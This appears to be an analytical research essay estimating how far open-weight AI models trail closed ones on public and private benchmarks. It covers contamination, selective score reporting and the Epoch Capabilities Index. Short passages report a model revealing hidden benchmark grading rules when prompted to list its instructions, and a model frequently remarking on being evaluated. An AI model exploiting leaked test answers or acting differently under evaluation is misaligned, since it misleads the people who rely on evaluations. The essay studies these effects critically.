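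A benchmark split into public and private halves can't detect whether a developer trained on similar tasks, because that training would raise scores on both halves. Altering familiar tasks is more revealing. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming test. An altered task might require lowercase filenames, for example. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

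Drops of 13 and 16 points would be more than enough to hide four months of lag, but only if closed models' scores barely fell. Qin and colleagues did not test any closed models, and some of the altered tasks may be harder than the originals.

Qin and colleagues also found signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro had information about hidden grading rules from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges. When they prompted the model to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Some rules may be guessable, since music textbooks give standard ranges for choir voices. But when the models solved tasks normally, an automatic judge found that K3.1 Pro mentioned hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for Kimi K3, released three months earlier. If the problem is as recent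 as these results suggest, it can't explain much of a difference that already existed in May.

The evidence on Kimi K3 is less direct. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that, in tests of biological work, the model referred far more often than Claude or GPT models to being evaluated. Heavy training on benchmark-like tasks could produce this habit, but the habit doesn't show that K3's scores are too high.

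Training towards a test can also improve a model's real ability. Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, describes a version of GLM-4.7 that the company Mercor trained on practice tasks for its own benchmark. The model rose from 17th to 4th on that benchmark's leaderboard. It also gained 5.7 points on APEX, a separate test of professional reasoning, and improved on two other outside tests. The experiment shows that a developer can train for a benchmark even when the scored questions are secret. However, Mercor had an interest in finding its data useful.

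*Gaperon* (2025) describes a language model that its developers trained on benchmark questions as an experiment. Its scores also rose on some benchmarks that they had left out of the training data, by up to 17 points on a medical test. If training on public tests also raises private scores, the difference between public and private lags understates the effect of that training.

Brand-new questions are the strictest check for contamination, and Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's creators wrote its 113 tasks from scratch to limit it. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that at the benchmark's launch in May, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks and the open model Kimi K2.6 solved 24%. Some closed models also scored low. GPT-5.4 mini solved 24%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro, solved none. The tasks are long, so the results may reflect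 how well models handle long work rather than which models had trained on older tests.

Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, presumes that the leading Chinese open labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American closed labs, because the Chinese labs want to appear close behind. He calls it naive to attribute their results to overfitting alone. The evidence mostly supports him. Training towards tests probably makes the lag look shorter on public benchmarks than it is, but nobody has measured how open and closed developers differ in this practice well enough to say by how many months.

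### Errors that lengthen the private lag

Evaluators with private questions often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's own service. WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks), METR's time horizons (the length of task that a model can complete half the time) and Epoch AI's FrontierMath all use outside hosts that promise not to keep the data. A faulty host can lower an open model's score without the evaluator noticing. Losing 5 points would add about two months to the lag at the rate assumed above. But poor hosting can't explain the whole lag, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers and still found large gaps on held-out tests.

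Closed developers may also have had an advantage on four of the eight private benchmarks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which affects both the main set and the harder Tier 4. ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 are only semi-private, and ARC Prize has to send the tasks to closed developers' servers to test their models. Access does not show that anyone trained on the questions. If a closed developer did, its models would have reached thresholds too early, making the lag look too long.

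WeirdML, SimpleBench (everyday reasoning) and METR's time horizons don't have this problem, and a single evaluator ran all the models on each. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier analysis of WeirdML alone, found that after 11 months open models had still not matched the advance made by OpenAI's o1. This long lag makes it unlikely that privileged access accounts for the whole lag on private benchmarks.

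The winner's curse is a smaller problem. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run, and benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones. Suppose a benchmark tests five closed models and two open ones, the models within each group are equally good, and each score has a random error of 2 points. On average, the top closed score will be about 2.3 points too high and the top open score about 1.1. The difference of 1.2 points makes the apparent lag half a month longer on both public and private benchmarks.

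### Self-reported scores and different subjects

On one public benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, the lag depends on self-reported scores. The researchers' data from Epoch AI had almost no Chinese open models for this test, so they added five from public sources, including developers' own reports. Every open model that stopped a clock on this test was one of those five. The closed models' scores came from the official leaderboard. Donahue found that developers' scores were on average 5 points higher than independent ones, and an error of that size would stop a clock one threshold too early.

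The public and private benchmarks also cover different subjects. The public ones test mathematics, science, general knowledge and ordinary programming, while the private ones include abstract puzzles, very long stories and research mathematics. The researchers found the longest lag in reasoning, but they couldn't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of secrecy because all three reasoning benchmarks were private.

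In another issue of Interconnects, Lambert says he expects open models to stay closest to the frontier in coding, because code is plentiful on GitHub and a computer can check whether a program works. That would shorten the lag on public programming tests without any cheating. But open models are far behind on WeirdML, which is also a coding test, so the lag may depend on how familiar the task is rather than whether it involves code.

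Several errors inflate the private lag estimate of 8 to 10 months, so contamination alone does not explain how it differs from the public estimate. The study suggests, but only as speculation, that the lag on real work is even longer, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from.

### Which trailing models have independent results

The private figure also depends on a small number of open models, because evaluators have tested the newest ones only patchily:

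| Evaluator | Trailing models tested | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| METR | DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking, both from 2025, on an older version of its time-horizon test | Any Chinese model on version 1.1, as of spring 2026 |
| ARC Prize | Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, was the latest on ARC-AGI-2 as of May | An official score for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Epoch AI | DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Maverick on GPQA Diamond, and GLM-5.3 on writing software exploits | Most Chinese open models on Humanity's Last Exam, and its own runs of DeepSWE |

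The METR gap comes from *louismegatron's Shortform*, which had to use the older data to compare Chinese and American models. In that data, Kimi K2 Thinking had a time horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was eight months older. METR's later results don't show whether Moonshot's newer models have caught up. Epoch AI copies its DeepSWE scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Epoch AI has more recent evidence on cyber security, where its *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that open models trail by six to seven months.

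The study found a private lag of 8 to 10 months, but a missing ARC-AGI-2 score for DeepSeek V4 Pro may have made the lag look longer than it was. A commenter on the study calculated that CAISI's score of 46% would put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind three models from November 2025, and eight or nine months behind Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro. Håvard Tveit Ihle, who worked on the study and runs WeirdML, agreed. Most of those gaps are shorter than the lag the study found.

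Ihle did not want to add CAISI's figure because its set-up differed from ARC Prize's. CAISI's scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were both about 6 points below the official ones. If the same gap applied to V4 Pro, its official score would be around 52%, and mixing the two sources would make it look weaker than it is. Ihle commented that few benchmarks cover both open and closed models well, span a long period and have comparable scores.

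The leading open models have also changed since May. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that in October K3.1 Pro passed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and a newer version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and even GPT-6 Astra, on Artificial Analysis' index. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights on 4 November. The May data cannot show whether K3.1 Pro is also close to the frontier on private tests.

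Artificial Analysis adds new open models much sooner than the private benchmarks do, but its index relies heavily on public tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on that index, while CAISI estimated the same model's overall lag at about six months.

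## The Epoch Capabilities Index: estimating gaps from sparse scores

A new open-weight model and its closed rival may have few benchmark results in common, or none. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can still compare them, because the results of other models show how the different benchmarks relate. It rests on the curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, as in CAISI's fit. The extra parameter, α (alpha), is the benchmark's slope. It sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A whole benchmark needs a slope because its tasks may all be about equally hard or range from easy to nearly impossible.

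Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 ECI points. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model has to gain about 35 ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same rise in score takes only 13 points.

Suppose Alder and Birch have no benchmark in common but are linked by a third invented model, Cedar, which has taken one of Alder's benchmarks and one of Birch's. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1. On the first, Alder scores 88% and Cedar 50%, which puts Alder 2 units above Cedar. On the second, Cedar scores 73% and Birch 50%, which puts Cedar 1 unit above Birch. Alder is therefore 3 units above Birch. But if Cedar happened to do unusually well on the second benchmark and scored 82%, the estimated gap would be 3.5 units, even though Alder's and Birch's scores were unchanged. The real fit reduces this risk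 by using many links at once to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores together.

Many sets of values would reproduce the benchmark scores equally well. The zero point is arbitrary, as on CAISI's scale, and so is the unit, because doubling every C and D while halving every α changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81. The ECI instead sets these two models at 150 and 130, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points.

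The paper's dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About 81% of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs have no score, and the average model has about seven scores. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The *Overview* also discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper.

### Why a model needs four scores

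If a model has only one score, its capability can always be set so that the curve fits that score exactly. The estimate then depends entirely on that result, which provides no information about how the benchmark relates to others. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores. When they relaxed this rule, most estimates hardly changed, but more models received implausibly high or low ones. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% fit a wide range of capabilities.

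Four scores still don't give a precise estimate. If each result scatters by 5 ECI points, as in the earlier examples, the average of four has a standard error of 2.5 points, or about two months of progress at the frontier. Running each test many times removes little of this scatter, because most of it comes from models being better at some things than others.

The paper's fit gives a rough check on the round figure of 5. Its predictions typically miss the actual scores by about 10 percentage points (the square root of the mean squared error, 0.0098). Near the middle of the curve, 10 percentage points correspond to about 5 ECI points on WeirdML and 2 on ARC-AGI. So 5 is plausible, but probably towards the high end for benchmarks with steep curves.

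### When empty cells bias the estimate

Each score is the curve's prediction plus a deviation, which is positive if the model did better than its overall capability implies. Missing scores cause no systematic error if the reason they are missing is unrelated to the deviation. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that coverage of smaller models is less complete because Epoch tends to test frontier models first. This makes the smaller models' estimates less precise but not systematically too high or too low. Leaving weak models off hard benchmarks also causes no systematic error, because the formula already accounts for capability and difficulty.

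Ho and colleagues tested this harmless kind of omission by dropping benchmarks at random 100 times and refitting the model each time. The median estimate of the frontier's progress was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all the data, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. That is reassuring about the long-run trend, but the test doesn't cover labs that deliberately leave out their worst results.

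The curves predict that a model at 150 on the ECI scale will score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. If it actually scores 69% and 62%, the WeirdML result alone implies a capability of 155.4, and the ARC-AGI result alone implies 147.7. Fitting both scores would put the model at about 149, because ARC-AGI's steeper curve gives it roughly five times the weight if the two tests are equally noisy. If the lab withholds the ARC-AGI score, the estimate rises to 155.4, and the model looks five months more advanced. One omission would normally matter less, since a real model has at least two more scores.

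The index's margins of error don't account for this problem. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which finds a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best one. It treats every score as a random draw around the curve's prediction and reports each model's mean capability with a 90% interval. That interval reflects the noise in the scores used in the fit. When a lab withholds its low scores, the remaining ones may agree more closely, so the interval can narrow while the estimate becomes less accurate.

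Withheld scores can also affect the estimates for other labs' models. If several labs publish a benchmark score only when they do well, the benchmark looks easier than it is. A lab that publishes all its scores then gets too little credit for its score on that benchmark.

Ho and colleagues also introduced some selection in preparing the data. When a model had several results on one benchmark at different settings, they kept the highest, which favours models with results at many settings. If the leading labs' models have more such results, the gap between leaders and followers will look slightly too large, which partly offsets the effect of any selective reporting by the followers.

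### Epoch AI's answer to cherry-picking

Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may report only flattering results, and that relying on their reports alone could bias the index. To guard against this, Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which are "reported regardless of outcome".

If all inputs count equally, independent scores reduce the bias from selective publication in proportion to their share of a model's inputs. In the earlier example, publishing the best five of ten results overstates a model's level by 3.7 ECI points. If those five results make up half of the model's inputs, the overstatement falls to 1.9 points, or about a month and a half. If they make up a quarter, it falls to 0.9 points, or less than a month.

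The FAQ doesn't give that share for any model, but it says Epoch AI added a set of older benchmarks to widen the range of difficulty and took the scores for them mainly from developers' model cards and technical reports. For newer benchmarks, Epoch AI relies on its own runs and on results from the benchmarks' creators. Few labs still run tests as old as WinoGrande on their best models, so most of the inputs for a 2026 model are probably independent. Cherry-picking in launch tables should therefore have little direct effect on the model's ECI.

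But independent scores are also incomplete, because outside evaluators have tested the newest Chinese open-weight models only patchily. A trailing model is therefore likely to have fewer scores than a leading one, and perhaps a less varied set. This mostly makes its estimate less certain, but it would also bias the estimate if evaluators tended to test open models on tasks that suit those models.

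Ho and colleagues looked for signs of gaming or selective reporting in the data. They sorted benchmarks from 2024 onwards by whether any of eight major labs had ever published a result on them. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from nine benchmarks that these labs had reported and once from ten that they had not. The models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large (the p-values averaged 0.22), so the result is not statistically significant.

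The 0.12-unit difference isn't clearly negligible either. It is about 3 points on the ECI scale, close to the 3.7 points from publishing the best five of ten. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter for a lag of four months. The test also put a benchmark in the first group if any of the eight labs had reported a score on it, even if the other seven had withheld theirs, so it didn't measure each lab's omissions. And because the 0.12 is an average over all models, it would change the gap between leaders and followers only if one group gained more than the other.

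### Kimi K2.6 and the width of an interval

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and in May Epoch AI gave it an ECI of 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, which Google had released on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind. The leader on the day K2.6 was released was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, about 6 points higher. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly 8 points.

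K2.6's interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The table shows the lag at both ends of it, and after a smaller error of 2 points each way:

| K2.6's true level | First closed model to reach it | Released | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148.4 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| 149.6 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 18 November 2025 | 5.1 months |
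| 153.6 | GPT-5.2 (153.7) | 11 December 2025 | 4.3 months |
| 159.3 | None yet | – | None: K2.6 would have led |

The lag is less uncertain than the interval implies, because much of the uncertainty is common to all the leading models. Read alone, the interval allows anything from a lead to a lag of more than eight months. K2.6's interval extends 3.2 points below its estimate and 7.7 above, and Gemini 3 Pro's extends 2.7 below and 7.9 above. GPT-5's extends 3.6 below and 7.6 above, even though its value is fixed at 150 by definition. Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by resampling the scores and refitting the index many times, and the similar intervals suggest that each refit moved the leading models up or down together. If K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both rise by 7 points, the lag between them is still five months.

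The current Bayesian method makes the intervals easier to read because the scores of GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet now have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

Small errors that affect only K2.6 still matter, as the 2-point rows show. No closed model in the table scores between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out more than three months apart. K2.6 is only 1.6 points above GPT-5, so a slightly lower score would add more than three months to its lag. A slightly higher score would remove less than a month.

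### Four months or six

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest ECI and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the resampled fits. This rule favors open models, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's ECI estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

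The six-month figure is closer to the ordinary meaning of lag. It also fits better with the average gap of 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), because the frontier, at about 15 points a year, takes a little over six months to gain 8 points. The four-month figure is better understood as the shortest average lag that the data don't clearly rule out.

Averaging the lag over days also gives a longer figure than measuring it at launch, because an open model falls further behind each day until a better one replaces it. K2.6 was five months behind on 20 April and more than six by 28 May, though its capability had not changed. The launch-day figure is the right one for checking a launch claim, while the daily average is closer to the lag a company faces if it chooses an open model today.

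In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and a gap of 7 points (0 to 14) for the period since January 2023. Epoch AI describes the 2026 gap as slightly larger, but the two estimates are weak evidence of a change. The October calculation averaged over levels of capability instead of days, and its confidence intervals are wide enough to include the newer figures.

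Whole models can be missing as well as single scores. In October, Epoch AI thought that the latest gap looked larger than it was, because recent open models such as MiniMax-M2 did not have enough results for an ECI. DeepSeek V4 Pro had no ECI in the May data either. If it was stronger than K2.6, the true lag over the last five weeks of the period was shorter than the estimate. Unreleased closed models make the gap look smaller than it is, and so would heavier training on public benchmarks by open developers. Epoch AI has since added a warning to its FAQ that such training could have this effect.

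### One scale or several

Estimating a gap from a few scores works best if a single number summarizes capability well, because a lab's published results then predict the ones it left out.

Benchmarks mostly agree on which models are better. Epoch AI compared the rankings on pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. Its summary gives 0.79 for benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 for those in different subjects, though its description of the analysis reverses the two figures. The median correlation between a benchmark and the ECI was higher, at 0.90, but this is partly circular because the index includes those benchmarks.

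Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. For example, the results on METR's time-horizon test run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. But estimating the gap between labs usually means comparing models released within a few months of each other. If such models varied only a third as much in general capability as the full set, but just as much in their particular strengths, a correlation of 0.73 across the full set would fall to about 0.23 among them. The single scale is therefore much better for measuring progress over several years than for ranking models released around the same time.

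Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second dimension in benchmark scores. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first component explains about half of the variation and gives positive weight to every benchmark listed, as a measure of general capability would. The second is only borderline significant. Models with high values on it tend to do well on agentic tasks and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest values all belonged to Claude models, and GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o were among the lowest.

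The analysis required a score in every cell, so Epoch AI filled the empty ones with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. This probably makes models look more alike than they are, because a model that is unusually weak on an untested benchmark is given an ordinary score there. The true second dimension could therefore be stronger than the one Epoch AI found.

The same post offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives results on all kinds of task, so improving it raises scores across the board. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark data, but they differ in what a lab's published scores imply about its missing ones. In the deep world, good mathematics results are evidence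 that the model would also do well on an unreported hacking test. In the contingent world, they are mostly evidence that the lab worked on mathematics, and a lab with fewer resources may not have worked on hacking as well. The post takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are strong in mathematics and weak in cyber, also fit that explanation.

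A larger dataset also supports using more than one dimension. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested several structures on answers from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. It scored each structure on how well it predicted held-back answers, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. A single general ability scored 0.90, and a general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark scored 0.95. Six unrelated abilities with no general one also scored 0.95, but they described the correlations between questions less well. So the general ability seems to be real, but it misses part of what each benchmark measures. Many of the models were variants of a few base models, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

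Adding dimensions to the ECI is difficult with so little data. One Bayesian extension has four skills: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores better than a single scale does, but only about 6% of the cells in its score table are filled. Repeated fits produced different sets of skills until its builders added further assumptions, including that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. If a lab leaves out its agentic results, the estimate of its agentic skill will depend heavily on that assumption, so the extension is poor at detecting when a lab's new model is worse than its predecessor.

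Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security. A model needs only two benchmarks in a domain to get a score. With a scatter of 5 points, a score based on two results has a standard error of 3.5 points, or about three months. The cyber index draws on many tests that aren't in the general ECI, so a model could be far behind in cyber security with little effect on its general score. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without any cyber scores, and the model's general score would be a poor guide to its cyber ability.

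### Correcting for withheld scores

The most direct remedy is to use only independent scores. If a model has four independent results and four more that its developer picked as the best of eight, using both sets overstates its capability by about 1.8 ECI points. Dropping the developer's four removes this bias but leaves fewer data, so the standard error is 2.5 points. The typical total error is about 2.5 points either way. The independent set is still better for judging a lab's claims, because its error is as likely to count against the lab as in its favour. Dropping developer scores is a bigger problem for new models, which may be left with fewer than four scores and lose their ECI.

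Another option is to refit the index without each benchmark in turn, which shows how much an estimate depends on any single published score. If four results put a model at 158, 152, 150 and 148, a simple average gives 152, and leaving out the first lowers it to 150. That one result would account for about a month and a half of the model's apparent progress. Refitting can't show the effect of a score that was never published.

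Economists have a method for that problem, which James Heckman developed in the 1970s to study wages. Researchers could see wages only for people who had jobs, and those people were not a random sample. Heckman's solution was to model both the wage and the decision to work. The equivalent for benchmarks would be to model both the score and the decision to publish it. If both have bell-shaped errors, the average overstatement of a published score is

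ρ × s × λ

where s is the scatter of the results and ρ (rho) is the correlation between doing better than predicted and being more inclined to publish. The last factor, λ (lambda), depends on how likely the lab was to publish that benchmark. It is 0.80 if the chance was 50% and about 0.20 if it was 90%. With s = 5 ECI points and ρ = 0.5, the correction is 2 points for a benchmark that the lab reports half the time, but only half a point for one it nearly always reports.

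The hard part is estimating ρ without seeing the withheld scores, which requires a variable that affects whether a lab publishes a result but not how well its model does. One candidate is the number of rivals that report the benchmark. If labs do better than predicted only on benchmarks that few rivals report, ρ is probably positive. But labs may train harder for popular benchmarks, which would raise their scores there and hide the effect. The correction also relies on the assumed bell curves, and with a handful of scores per model it could easily add more error than it removes.

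Worst-case bounds, which the economist Charles Manski developed, need far fewer assumptions. Instead of estimating the missing scores, the reader works out the answer for the lowest and highest values they could have. Suppose that Birch has published results on six of ten benchmarks, with an average of 70%, and Alder averages 75% on all ten and also on those six. The published scores suggest a gap of 5 percentage points. The possible gap on all ten depends on what the reader assumes about the missing four:

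| Assumption about the four missing scores | Birch's average on all ten | Gap to Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0% to 100% | 42% to 82% | Birch 7 points ahead to 33 behind |
| Their average is no higher than the published one | 42% to 70% | 5 to 33 points behind |
| Also no lower than the previous model's 50% on those four | 62% to 70% | 5 to 13 points behind |

With no assumptions, the bounds don't show which model is better. With two modest assumptions, the gap is between 5 and 13 points. If the missing scores are no better than the published ones, the published scores alone give the smallest possible gap, which is the most favourable case for the lab. The third row needs evidence that the model didn't get worse, and it doesn't hold if the lab withheld the scores because the model did get worse.

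Researchers have at least partly applied the first two remedies to AI benchmarks. Epoch AI supplements developers' reports with independent results, and Ho and colleagues refitted their model on different sets of benchmarks. The ECI's published method doesn't model the decision to publish or include worst-case bounds. Bounds would be easy to add to a launch table because they require only the published scores and some arithmetic. They also show how much further testing would help. In this example, an outside evaluator who ran one of the four missing benchmarks would remove a quarter of the range in the first row.
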